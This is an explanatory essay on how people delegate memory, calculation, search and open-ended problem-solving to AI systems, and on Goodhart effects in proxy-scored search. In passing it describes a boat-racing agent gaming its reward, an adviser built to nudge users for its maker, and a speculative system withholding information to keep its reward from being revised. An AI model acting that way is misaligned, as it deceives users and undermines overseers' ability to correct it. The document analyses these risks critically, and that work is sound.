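# Human-AI Cognitive Augmentation and the Control of Delegated Work

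## Cognitive augmentation and the control problem

Cognitive augmentation is the use of an external system to raise what a person can remember, work out, find or solve. Writing, slide rules and library catalogues do this, as do AI systems that summarise papers or analyse data. Augmentation becomes delegation when the person hands over a task along with some of the decisions about how to do it. Someone who multiplies two numbers on a pocket calculator hands over hardly any decisions, while someone who asks an AI system why a set of results looks odd hands over many, often without noticing which ones.

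Delegation raises the control problem, which is how to make an AI system do what its users intend while keeping the ability to correct or stop it. This problem arises in ordinary work. For example, over a week, a materials scientist who tests protective coatings for steel asks an AI system to recall a paper she half remembers, compute a statistic from her measurements, search the literature, and finally find a new explanation for why one batch of coated plates lasted longer in humid air, when accepted theory predicts that they should fail sooner. All four requests are for help with thinking, but they differ in how much she has settled before she asks.

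### What Licklider and Engelbart left to the person

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a partnership in which computers would take part in thinking as it happened. Until then, people had mostly used them to run finished programs. Licklider, an American psychologist who had moved into computing, had tried in 1957 to log what he did during the hours he counted as work. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting figures from six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech, because no two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio alike. Once he could compare the figures, he saw what he needed in a few seconds. The log covers only Licklider, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. He also observed, probably more importantly, that he chose problems to an embarrassing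 extent by whether the clerical work was feasible.

He therefore wanted the machine to do the clerical part. It would turn a hypothesis into a testable model, run the model against data, simulate, plot graphs and answer questions. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle situations the programs weren't written to handle. The computer could make elementary evaluations of a proposed course of action where formal statistics allowed it, but it would have "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising what was relevant. People would also supply rough memories of earlier research, such as that somebody did related work around 1947, and roughly which journal might have printed it.

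Licklider's paper distinguishes instructions to computers, which specify a course step by step, from instructions to people, which specify a goal and a criterion for telling when they have reached it. Someone travelling from Boston to Los Angeles, for example, doesn't set out with every turn written down. Licklider wanted computers to accept goals too, because people think more easily that way. He treated this as a problem of language between person and machine, but it is also a problem of control, because whoever gives a computer a goal instead of a course lets it choose the route. He did not expect the human share of the work to be permanent. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines might eventually do most thinking alone, after an interim of perhaps 10 years or perhaps 500.

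Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, aimed more broadly to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and derive a solution. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave the example of an architect who uses a computer as a "clerk". When the architect enters a six-inch slab floor and twelve-inch concrete walls, the computer redraws the building. It also retrieves handbook data on request. When he checks for glare, it calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect thought of the layouts before he sat down and chose to check for glare himself, and the computer never proposes a design.

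Engelbart treated a trained person, together with language, artefacts and methods, as a single system, whereas Licklider had divided the labour function by function. He attributed the added intelligence to the whole system rather than to any one part, and he expected a change in one component to affect the rest. To illustrate this, he and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and had to write larger if they hurried. Engelbart inferred that a culture with only such pencils would have developed different records and probably different concepts. That inference goes well beyond the demonstration, and he claimed only a little intuitive support from it.

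Engelbart's system also includes what he called the executive capability, which in writing a memo means calling on planning, composing, typing and distributing at the right moments. He traced this capability to habit, strategy, rules of thumb and intuition. The computers he imagined ran their processes "in automatic response to human direction". A system that plans its own sequence of steps takes over part of the executive capability, which neither his clerk nor Licklider's plotting machine did.

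### A notebook as part of a mind

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that when a person and their equipment form one system, the equipment is sometimes part of the person's mind. Its first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with a button, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the head. Players press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Most people would call the rotation thinking if a brain implant did it, and Clark and Chalmers saw no reason to treat the button differently merely because it is outside the skull.

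Clark and Chalmers then extended their argument from processing to belief. In their example, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in it and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory. They argued that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook plays the same part in his life as memory plays in hers. Brie Gertler, a philosopher who has examined the argument, considers the step about belief more contentious than the one about processing. It is a stronger claim, since someone could accept that a calculator takes part in a calculation but deny that a page holds a belief.

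Clark and Chalmers named four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without it where it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he reads there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers thought it arguable whether past endorsement should be required, but they kept the other three criteria. The Internet of 1998 would probably fail these criteria for most people. Certain files on a person's own computer might meet them, and in principle a secretary or collaborator might too.

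Erler and Müller, in *AI as IA*, report the common view that a calculator is a useful tool but does not enhance the person, because it relieves us of mathematical reasoning without improving our mathematical ability. They use the wider term "intellectual augmentation" to cover both tools and enhancements, so that one can study the help they give without first settling where the mind ends. Clark and Chalmers would reply that losing the external part lowers competence, just as losing part of the brain would. This shows that we depend on the external part, but the Tetris timings cannot settle whether such dependence is enough to make it part of the mind, which is the question in dispute.

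The automatic endorsement matters most for control. Clark and Chalmers imagined a Twin Otto who once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, and so walks to 51st Street. Otto at least filled his notebook himself, whereas the materials scientist has never seen the explanation an AI system is about to give her, so she can't have endorsed it. If she came to accept the system's answers as Otto accepts his notebook, it would come closer to being part of her mind, and she would have stopped checking it. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) applies the older idea to current systems, on the ground that building hybrid thinking systems is basic to human nature. That may well be right, but relying on these systems can still leave errors uncorrected, even if it comes naturally.

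### Three ways to get the wrong result

If the scientist gets back something she did not want, the system may have misunderstood her. For example, she asks for the average lifetime of the plates "without the bad ones", meaning those that a courier scratched, and the system drops the plates that failed early. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, lists this as the task identification problem, which is how to pinpoint what you want a system to do and not do. What it should not do is harder to write down, since few users think to forbid actions that would never occur to them.

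A system may also understand the user and still pursue something else. Erler and Müller describe an AI adviser whose manufacturer has programmed it to nudge users towards choices that favour the company. The nudging works only if the adviser has a good grasp of what its user wants. Such a mismatch can also arise unintentionally. Developers often train systems on a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a test score or a rating, and a system can optimise the score so heavily that the result stops serving the real aim (over-optimisation, or Goodhart's law).

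The system may also do what she asked when the request itself was mistaken. Suppose she wrongly believes that a humidity sensor has drifted and tells the system to correct all the readings. The system makes the correction flawlessly, and the anomaly disappears from her data. Twin Otto's notebook failed him in the same way, by giving back exactly what he had written in it.

These problems can look identical from her desk, where she may see only an incorrect number or a missing anomaly, but they need quite different remedies. Clarifying questions help when the system misunderstands her, but they do little when it has another aim, because it can ask excellent questions and then recommend its maker's product. Strict obedience makes things worse when the request itself is mistaken. The system could protect her from her own mistake by overruling her, but she would lose some of her power to correct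 it, and keeping that power is half of what control means. Warning her about the sensor and waiting for an answer would leave her more of that power, provided that the system can tell a mistaken request from an unusual one.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *AI as Part of Self* that talk of control wrongly assumes a separate agent that people must constrain, when current systems already shape what their users attend to and which options they consider. They want designers to treat person and AI as one cognitive system whose parts regulate each other, with the person still setting goals and making value judgements. *AI as Part of Self* is a position paper that relies on theory and other people's experiments. Its argument seems strongest for mistaken requests, where the error starts in the user's own thinking and constraining the machine would not fix it. The argument seems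 much weaker for the manufacturer's adviser, because someone who regards that adviser as part of herself is, if anything, less likely to notice whose interests it serves.

### Tools, oracles, genies and agents

The damage from any of these failures depends on how far the system gets before a person looks at the result. A tool AI returns information or options and leaves the choice and the action to a person. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, some people argue that tools are less risky than agents and propose solving the alignment problem by building only tools. People disagree about whether a tool would remain a tool.

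Two further terms, "oracle" and "genie", come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading notes *Superintelligence 15* define an oracle as a system that only answers questions, and a genie as one that carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A pocket calculator counts as a narrow, superhuman oracle. The word "oracle" describes only a system's output. The system itself may be a plain tool, or it may be an agent with its own goals that can act on the world only by answering, and the person reading the answers may not be able to tell which. Even an oracle that works as intended can be misused.

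A command to a genie may not capture what the user intends. Bostrom wanted a genie that would try to understand and obey the user's intentions, not just her exact words. The genie pauses after each command so the user can inspect the result, but she can't inspect the work while a command is being carried out, and a single command can be large. Arbital's *Oracle* classifies oracles as a subtype of genie, presumably because answering a question is also a limited task.

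An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* distinguishes agentic systems by their capacity to monitor, criticise and redirect their own plans as well as generate them. This capacity is close to Engelbart's executive capability, except that the machine has it. The categories overlap, since a genie acts as an agent while it carries out a command. The same product can serve as a tool or an agent, depending on the request and its scope, meaning the actions, data and resources the user has authorised.

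### The scientist's four requests

The materials scientist might type all four requests into the same window. The decisions that leave her hands are different each time.

| Request | What the machine decides | What the scientist still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a half-remembered paper | Which paper fits her description | Whether this is the one she meant |
| Compute a statistic | How to do the calculation, and anything she left unstated, such as how to treat missing readings | Which statistic, on which data, and what the result means |
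| Search the literature | Which terms to try, which papers are relevant, what to leave out, when to stop | The question, and what to make of the papers she receives |
| Find a new explanation for the anomaly | Which hypotheses to consider, which observations need explaining, what makes an explanation good | The general aim, and whether to accept the answer |

Licklider left recalling papers to people, but it is the easiest of the four tasks to delegate. The system acts as an oracle, the user will recognize the paper when she sees it, and a misunderstanding takes her a minute to fix.

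When she asks for the statistic, how much she delegates depends largely on her wording. If she names the test and the plates, she has specified a course in Licklider's sense, and the machine does only the arithmetic. If she asks whether the humid batch "really" lasted longer, she has specified a goal, and the machine also chooses the test and perhaps which plates to exclude. She may not be able to tell from the single number it returns that it made these choices.

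When a researcher delegates a literature search to an AI system, the system judges which papers are relevant, a kind of judgement in which Licklider wanted the computer to stay secondary. If it returns twenty papers, she cannot see which others it left out, so a system built to favour one publisher's journals could give her a list that looks as thorough as an unbiased one.

*Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) synthesizes the papers and discussions from a workshop of 56 researchers and designers. It reports that experts in research and journalism are keen to offload routine tasks but hesitate to hand over higher-level analysis to systems they suspect of lacking nuance and context. It also describes work with generative AI as shifting from producing material to framing tasks and assessing the output. A workshop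 synthesis cannot establish how common the experts' hesitation is, but that hesitation falls roughly where Licklider drew his line.

The request for a new explanation crosses that line because the scientist supplies neither hypotheses nor criteria, both of which were on his list of what people would supply. If she also lets the system order new tests on the plates, it becomes an agent that can run experiments. She still makes the final judgement, but she will have to decide what counts as a good explanation after she has already seen a fluent one. She has also told the system that there is something to explain. If a technician swapped the labels on two batches, there is no anomaly, but a system that does exactly as she asked will still give her an explanation.

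## Handing over memory, calculation and search

The scientist's first three requests are bounded tasks, meaning she could describe an acceptable answer before seeing one. A bounded task still leaves the system some choices, and errors tend to come from choices the user did not know she had left open. This problem is easiest to see in calculation, which has the simplest mechanism.

### Calculation

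A language model writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, which is a poor way to multiply long numbers. Many assistants therefore pass the arithmetic to an ordinary program. The model writes a few lines of code based on the user's question and data, a computer runs them, and the model puts the result into a sentence. *AUGUSTUS* (Jain, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant with a similar division of labour, in which the language model fills in the values that a function needs and the function does the rest. Arithmetic done this way is about as reliable as a pocket calculator's. The translation from question to code is less reliable, so the program may calculate accurately but answer the wrong question.

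Suppose the scientist tested ten plates in humid air for 1,000 hours. Six failed, after 650 hours on average, and four were still intact at the end, so her table has no failure time for them. In the comparison batch, all ten plates failed, after 700 hours on average. She asks which batch lasted longer. A program that skips blank cells compares 650 with 700 and reports that the humid batch did worse. A program that counts the intact plates at 1,000 hours each gets a humid average of 790, which is still too low because those plates had not failed yet. Both programs do the arithmetic correctly. It is hard to know how often this happens in practice, since a mistranslated question produces a valid number and no error message.

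She can guard against this mistake with little effort. She can state the rule for intact plates in her request, or have the program report how many plates it used, since "650 hours, from 6 plates" would reveal the mistake. She can also run the same code on a small made-up table whose answer she already knows. All of this depends on her knowing that intact plates matter. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe a study of students who debugged machine-learning code with AI help. Students who already understood the problem asked specific, planned questions and did better, while the others asked more open-ended questions and followed the AI down unproductive paths. The first group's knowledge alone might explain its better results, whatever questions it asked, but people also need such knowledge to write a complete specification.

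### Memory

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, so older conversations have to be kept in a store outside the model until they are retrieved. Jain and colleagues describe this process as a loop in which the system encodes what the user tells or shows it, stores what seems important, retrieves what is relevant to the current conversation, and acts, usually by replying. In their assistant, the model determines when to search the store, without the user asking.

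The user seldom decides what is important enough to store either. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's memory, taken from the chat histories of 80 volunteers. They searched the users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "save" or "add to memory" and found an explicit request behind only 84 entries, or 4 per cent. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the trigger words they list are English and 48 of the volunteers lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But the search would have had to miss a great many requests for users to have asked for most of the entries.

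According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT can save details that might be useful later but should not save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues nevertheless found that 7 per cent of entries contained information in categories specially protected by European data law, and that 35 per cent of the volunteers had something about their health in memory. These figures are approximate because a language model did the labelling and agreed with the human annotators only 74 per cent of the time.

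The entries mostly reflected what people had said. A model acting as judge rated 77 per cent of them as direct statements or fair paraphrases, 14 per cent as logical inferences, and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low ratings arose because the judge did not have access to files the user had uploaded. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana, which is probably true but not something the user said. Dash and colleagues also report that 84 per cent of the memories are directly grounded in what users said. That figure seems less informative because it measures word overlap with text that included ChatGPT's own earlier memories. The overlap with the user's latest message alone was 47 per cent.

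Users can review, change and delete these entries. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, think such controls matter because people forget by default, whereas an AI system keeps everything unless someone designs it to forget. They imagine a financial assistant that reminds a user of the impulsive purchases she regretted last January. The reminder may help her, but it also makes the assistant the authority on what she said, and she has no comparable record to check it against. They recommend visible logs, deletion tools and preset retention periods, and predict that people with these controls will feel less watched and censor themselves less. The paper is conceptual and does not test this prediction.

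Another form of control works before anything is stored. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rewrites a message so that it no longer reveals a sensitive detail about its sender. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general request for strategies for quitting. They report that over 94 per cent of the rewritten messages kept the sensitive detail from being attributed to the user. However, they tested the tool on open models that only roughly imitate ChatGPT's memory.

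A stored fact also has to come back at the right moment. *Eywa* (2026) reports a test of one memory system on 500 questions about long chat histories. The system passed on 88.2 per cent of the questions, and its developers sorted the remaining 59 failures by the stage at which the fact went missing:

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The system never stored the fact | 12 |
| It stored the fact but did not retrieve it | 27 |
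| It found the fact but dropped it before the answering stage | 12 |
| It needed to combine several memories | 7 |
| The answering model had the evidence and did not use it | 1 |

These are the developers' own results, and the same language model wrote the memories, answered the questions and judged the answers. Still, the breakdown suggests a limit to user control. A user who inspects her saved memories could notice the 12 missing facts, but she would see nothing wrong in the 39 cases where the system had stored the fact and failed to retrieve it.

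Other evaluations find that AI systems recall distant information less accurately. In *MemOps* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy was 0.916 when the relevant evidence was close by and 0.790 when it had to work through a long context. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 0.848 to 0.663. *MemTrace* (2026) tracks 835 facts about 20 users across 13 memory configurations, and finds that systems that rely on a long context answer well about recent facts but become less accurate as the facts age.

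Most memory benchmarks score answers to questions, but *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether the system acts on the latest value of a fact. The scientist might tell her assistant in March that she distrusts the humidity sensor, and in April that a technician has recalibrated it. If she asked about the sensor in May, the assistant may well give the right history. But if she asked it to analyse new readings, it could retrieve the March complaint and discount good data, and she would have no reason to suspect it had done so. She is safer repeating the current facts in her request, because the assistant then doesn't have to retrieve them.

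### Search

When the scientist asks for papers on coated steel in humid air, the system first chooses whether to search the web or answer from what the model learned in training. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 user questions to several models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. A model judge scored GPT-5.3-chat's factual accuracy at 3.50 out of 5 on the questions it searched for, against 2.81 on the same questions with search switched off. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's factual accuracy was slightly lower with search, at 3.29 against 3.41.

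The model then turns the request into a query. In the real conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, nearly 80 per cent of user messages were longer than 20 words, while almost all queries had fewer than 15. The query can easily leave out qualifications in the request. If the scientist wants results from outdoor exposure rather than accelerated salt-spray tests, a query such as "steel coating humidity corrosion lifetime" will bring back both.

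Next, a search engine ranks the pages. Ten websites supplied 21 per cent of ChatGPT's results and 32 per cent of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for both, but Claude's search never returned either. ChatGPT received about 43 links for each message that led to a search and cited about four. The system has therefore filtered the material for relevance several times before the user reads a sentence, using criteria she never stated and cannot see.

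The broadest test of the finished answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), produced by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 per cent, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. Gemini raised the overall rate, with significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 per cent for the other three.

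Some kinds of question led to far more problems than others. Excluding sourcing issues, journalists found significant issues in 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48 per cent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The World Cup question has a fixed answer that anyone can look up, while the answer to the trade war question changes by the week and depends on what counts as a trade war.

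The 45 per cent figure may not apply to today's assistants. The systems tested are now more than a year old, and they were already improving. The share of answers to the BBC's questions with significant issues had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent since an earlier round. The prompts also asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which may have made sourcing harder. The raters worked for organisations that want AI companies to change how they treat news. These limitations do not explain away the sourcing problem, which newer studies also find.

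In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports on research questions and then opened the links. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the specific claim only 39 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A user who checks only that a link leads to a page on the right topic will therefore catch few of these errors.

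When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell in both models tested this way, from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model calibrated against human review judged whether the claims were supported. The method treats each citation as covering every uncited sentence before it in the same passage, so it probably tests some citations against sentences they were never meant to cover. Other benchmarks give quite different numbers, so users can't look up a single error rate for AI search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark that found citation accuracy of 78 to 94 per cent and another in which the best citation-quality score was 65 per cent.

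A claim can also go further than the evidence that supports it. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. For example, a summary might say that a coating resists corrosion when it survived one laboratory's test. For each main conclusion in a report, they had one AI agent collect supporting evidence from the cited documents and another collect evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. On one set of research questions, 29 per cent of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Luna scored 3 or worse, which they count as material smoothing, compared with 52 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research. These shares may be too high, since a human annotator agreed with only 62 per cent of the model's flags in a sample of 73 claims.

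The agents seem to smooth conclusions partly because they don't read much. Luna opened 19 per cent of the pages it cited and otherwise worked from search snippets, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, Luna's share of smoothed conclusions fell from 29 to 12 per cent and Sonnet 5's from 61 to 25 per cent. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone reduced smoothing nearly as much. The researchers also noticed more smoothing when a question asked which of two approaches looked more promising, perhaps because such a question presupposes a winner. The scientist could instead ask what each approach has achieved and under what conditions, then compare them herself.

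She can also open the sources for the two or three claims she plans to act on and look for the sentence that supports each one. This won't catch everything, since Amani and colleagues found that between 14 and 53 per cent of claims from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were based on pages that the assistant had retrieved but not cited. Missing papers are even harder to check for, but if the list omits one she knows is central, she has some reason to distrust the rest.

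### A cost test for delegation

All these checks take time, and at some point it is quicker to do the task oneself. The following test is an illustration with invented numbers. Delegation pays when

I + V + p·d·R + p(1 − d)·L < the cost of doing the task oneself

Here, I is the cost of instructing the system, and V is the cost of checking its work. p is the probability that the result contains an error, and d is the share of errors that the user catches. R is the cost of repairing a caught error, and L is the loss from a missed one.

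Suppose the scientist would need 60 minutes to do the literature search herself. Instructing the system takes 5 minutes, checking a result takes 10, and fixing an error takes 20. One result in ten contains an error. If she misses an error, she runs a useless set of tests and loses 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. The first row below shows the result if she catches four errors in five. Each of the other rows changes one or two of these numbers.

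| Case | Expected cost in minutes | Does delegation pay? |
|---|---|---|
| She catches 80 per cent of errors (d = 0.8) | 56.6 | Yes, just |
| She catches 20 per cent (d = 0.2) | 175.4 | No |
| She catches 20 per cent, but a missed error costs only 100 minutes | 23.4 | Yes |
| She catches 20 per cent, but only one result in fifty contains an error | 47.1 | Yes |

With the original numbers, the scientist breaks even at a catch rate, d, of about 78 per cent. The evaluations above measure how often systems go wrong, but not how many of the errors users catch, so she would have to guess d, and a moderately optimistic guess could hide a large loss. Her d may also drop over the years if she loses the skill to do such searches herself.

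Error rates from most studies can't be used directly as p, because they count errors per claim, while p is the chance of an error anywhere in the result. If each claim in a summary has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a summary with twenty claims contains at least one error about 64 per cent of the time. The test also slightly favours the scientist doing the search herself, because it assumes that she makes no mistakes. And it uses averages, which are a poor guide when a single missed error could be ruinous.

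The test shows which properties make a bounded task controllable. A complete specification lowers p because it leaves the system fewer choices to get wrong. Quick checking keeps V small, so the user can check enough to raise d. If checking took an hour, delegation would not be worthwhile here even with a flawless system. Reversible results lower L, which can make up for weak checking, as the third row shows. An answer on a screen is easy to discard, but if the system is also allowed to order the tests, someone needs to approve the order first.

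The scientist's statistic can have all three properties once she has written down what to do with intact plates. With memory, she can state the current facts and delete a wrong entry, but she may not notice when an outdated entry has influenced an answer. A literature search is the hardest of the three to specify, because she can't name papers she has never heard of.

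## Why open-ended problem-solving is harder to hand over

The scientist's fourth request, for a new explanation of why one batch of plates outlasted what theory predicts, is an open-ended task because nobody can list or fully describe the acceptable answers in advance. Three things make it harder to hand over than a calculation or a literature search. First, she cannot write a complete specification, and her aim shifts as results come in. Second, the system has to search widely, and a wide search tends to select candidates that score well because of errors in the scoring. Third, she has no known answer to compare the system's answer with. Each difficulty can occur without the others, and a remedy for one may not help with the rest.

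### An unfinished specification and a moving aim

In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called the problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems that science had learned to handle. They argued that nobody can describe a policy problem definitively, and that people disagree about what would count as the public good. They concluded that a policy can't be correct or false, and that it makes no sense to call one optimal without severe qualifications. A city that wants a better bus network, for example, has to weigh faster journeys for commuters against more stops for people without cars. Its planners may not discover that they disagree about this until they see a draft map.

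The scientist's problem is only partly like the city's. Whether a residue on the steel slowed the corrosion has a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's values, so Rittel and Webber would presumably have called that question tame. But she also has to decide how much of the accepted theory she is willing to give up and when to stop looking, and those decisions are closer to the city's. She may not know her view on either until she has seen a few candidate explanations.

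Contract law and economics provide a less demanding account of the same difficulty. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares instructing an AI system with hiring a person. No real contract states what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation, as an ideal one would. Neither party to the seemingly complete agreement "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. People leave such gaps because they cannot think of every situation, because drafting takes effort, and because some conditions are too hard to describe or verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect the same gaps, for much the same reasons, in a reward function, the formula used to score how good each outcome is for an AI system's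 task.

They illustrate this with a robot that earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. If someone later puts a vase of water in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase. Law and custom add implied terms to her contract, and she knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed. A simple rule against breaking things couldn't replace those terms. A broken vase may not matter if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, but it may matter a great deal if the vase is sacred to the patients.

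Implied terms also explain why supervisors can give doctoral students open-ended projects with instructions no fuller than the scientist's. An incomplete specification does little harm if the recipient fills the gaps as the user would have. Current language models have learned a lot from text about what people take for granted, and most would probably avoid damaging the vase. However, custom gives the least guidance in areas where nobody has worked before. Scientists have a firm norm against discarding measurements without saying so, but no custom settles whether an explanation for these plates may assume an impurity that nobody has measured.

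Even if the system fills the gaps in the request correctly on Monday, the scientist's aim may change by Wednesday. Suppose the system finds that the long-lived batch came from a supplier who rinses the steel differently. She may now care more about whether the rinse could replace the coating, which she could not have asked before she knew about the rinse. If the system continues with Monday's request, its answer may be good but will no longer address what she most wants to know.

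In what economists call planned renegotiation, the parties deliberately leave a contract incomplete because they expect to learn more and revise it then. By analogy, a short request with a date for revising it may serve the scientist better than a long one based on what she knew at the start. Revision also has drawbacks. In human contracts, someone who benefits from the old terms may have to be bought out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the possibility that a very capable system, predicting that people will rewrite its reward, could withhold information to preserve the original reward, though they call their analysis of such systems speculative. For most users today, the only drawback is probably the time it takes to read and understand what the system has found before revising the request.

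### A wide search selects for errors in the score

To find an explanation that nobody has given, the system has to generate many candidates and rank them. Because it can't check which are true, it has to rank them by a proxy, such as how closely each candidate fits the data or how highly another model rates it. Any such proxy is subject to Goodhart's law, and the usual examples involve a system that exploits its proxy. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to spin in circles around the targets without finishing the race. Simply selecting the highest-scoring candidates produces a milder version of the problem, even when none of them exploits the proxy.

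Suppose each candidate has a true value V, and the proxy gives it a score U = V + E, where E is the measurement error. Suppose also that V and E are independent and that both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system generates n candidates and returns the one with the highest U.

The expected maximum of n standard normal draws is about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. The score U has a standard deviation of √2, so the expected top score is √2 times that expected maximum. V and E have identical distributions and contribute to U in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of the winning score. The winner's expected true value is therefore that expected maximum divided by √2.

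| Candidates (n) | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value | Expected error | True value if V were visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The proxy's errors average zero across all candidates, but the winner's score is too high on average, because an error in a candidate's favor makes that candidate more likely to win. Someone who takes the winning score at face value will expect twice what she gets, and the absolute gap widens as the search grows.

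However, searching more still helps in this example. The true value rises in every row, though each tenfold increase in candidates adds less than the one before. A user who knows about the effect can correct for it by halving the score. The right discount depends on how noisy the proxy is. If the errors were three times as spread out as the true values, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates would have an expected true value of only 0.79 and an expected error of 7.14. Proxies for open-ended work are probably noisier than proxies for bounded work, and the scientist has no easy way to find out by how much.

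The problem gets worse when the proxy measures only part of the aim. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who argued in 1991 that it may be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to tie their pay to pupils' test scores. Teachers paid by scores would spend more time on test preparation and less on hard-to-measure work such as creative problem-solving. More generally, a weaker reward for the measurable part can leave more effort for the rest. The scientist can easily measure how closely an explanation fits the data, but not whether it makes physical sense. A system scored only on fit can add assumptions until its curve passes through every point. She might do better to treat all explanations that fit within measurement error as equal on fit, then choose among them on other grounds.

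### When more search gains nothing

The reassuring part of the table depends on how the errors are distributed. Under a normal distribution, very large errors are so rare that a very high score usually requires a high true value too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, whose chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size increases. Large errors are still uncommon under such a distribution, but much more common than under a normal one.

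An invented example shows the difference. Half of the candidate explanations are right (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = 0). The system keeps only candidates whose score, V + E, reaches some threshold. In one case, E is standard normal. In the other, E is heavy-tailed. It is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x.

| Threshold | Share of kept candidates that are right, normal error | Share that are right, heavy-tailed error |
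|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 67% |
| 4 | 98% | 57% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |
| 100 | practically all | 50% |

A stricter threshold keeps improving the result when scoring errors are normally distributed, but when they are heavy-tailed, it helps only up to a point. Beyond that, the benefit shrinks until the kept candidates are right only about half the time. To score 100, a right candidate needs an error of 99 and a wrong one needs an error of 100. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, those two errors are almost equally likely, so being right hardly affects which candidates get through.

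Kwa and colleagues prove the general result under these assumptions:

- V and E are independent.
- V has a finite average.
- E is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. It means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them has almost certainly supplied nearly all of it.
- Very high true values are much rarer than equally large errors.

Under these conditions, as the threshold rises without limit, the expected V of the candidates above it falls back to the average V of all candidates. The search then gains nothing, which they call "catastrophic Goodhart". They also prove that if the errors are independent, their tails are light enough, and V has no upper bound, the expected V instead grows without limit.

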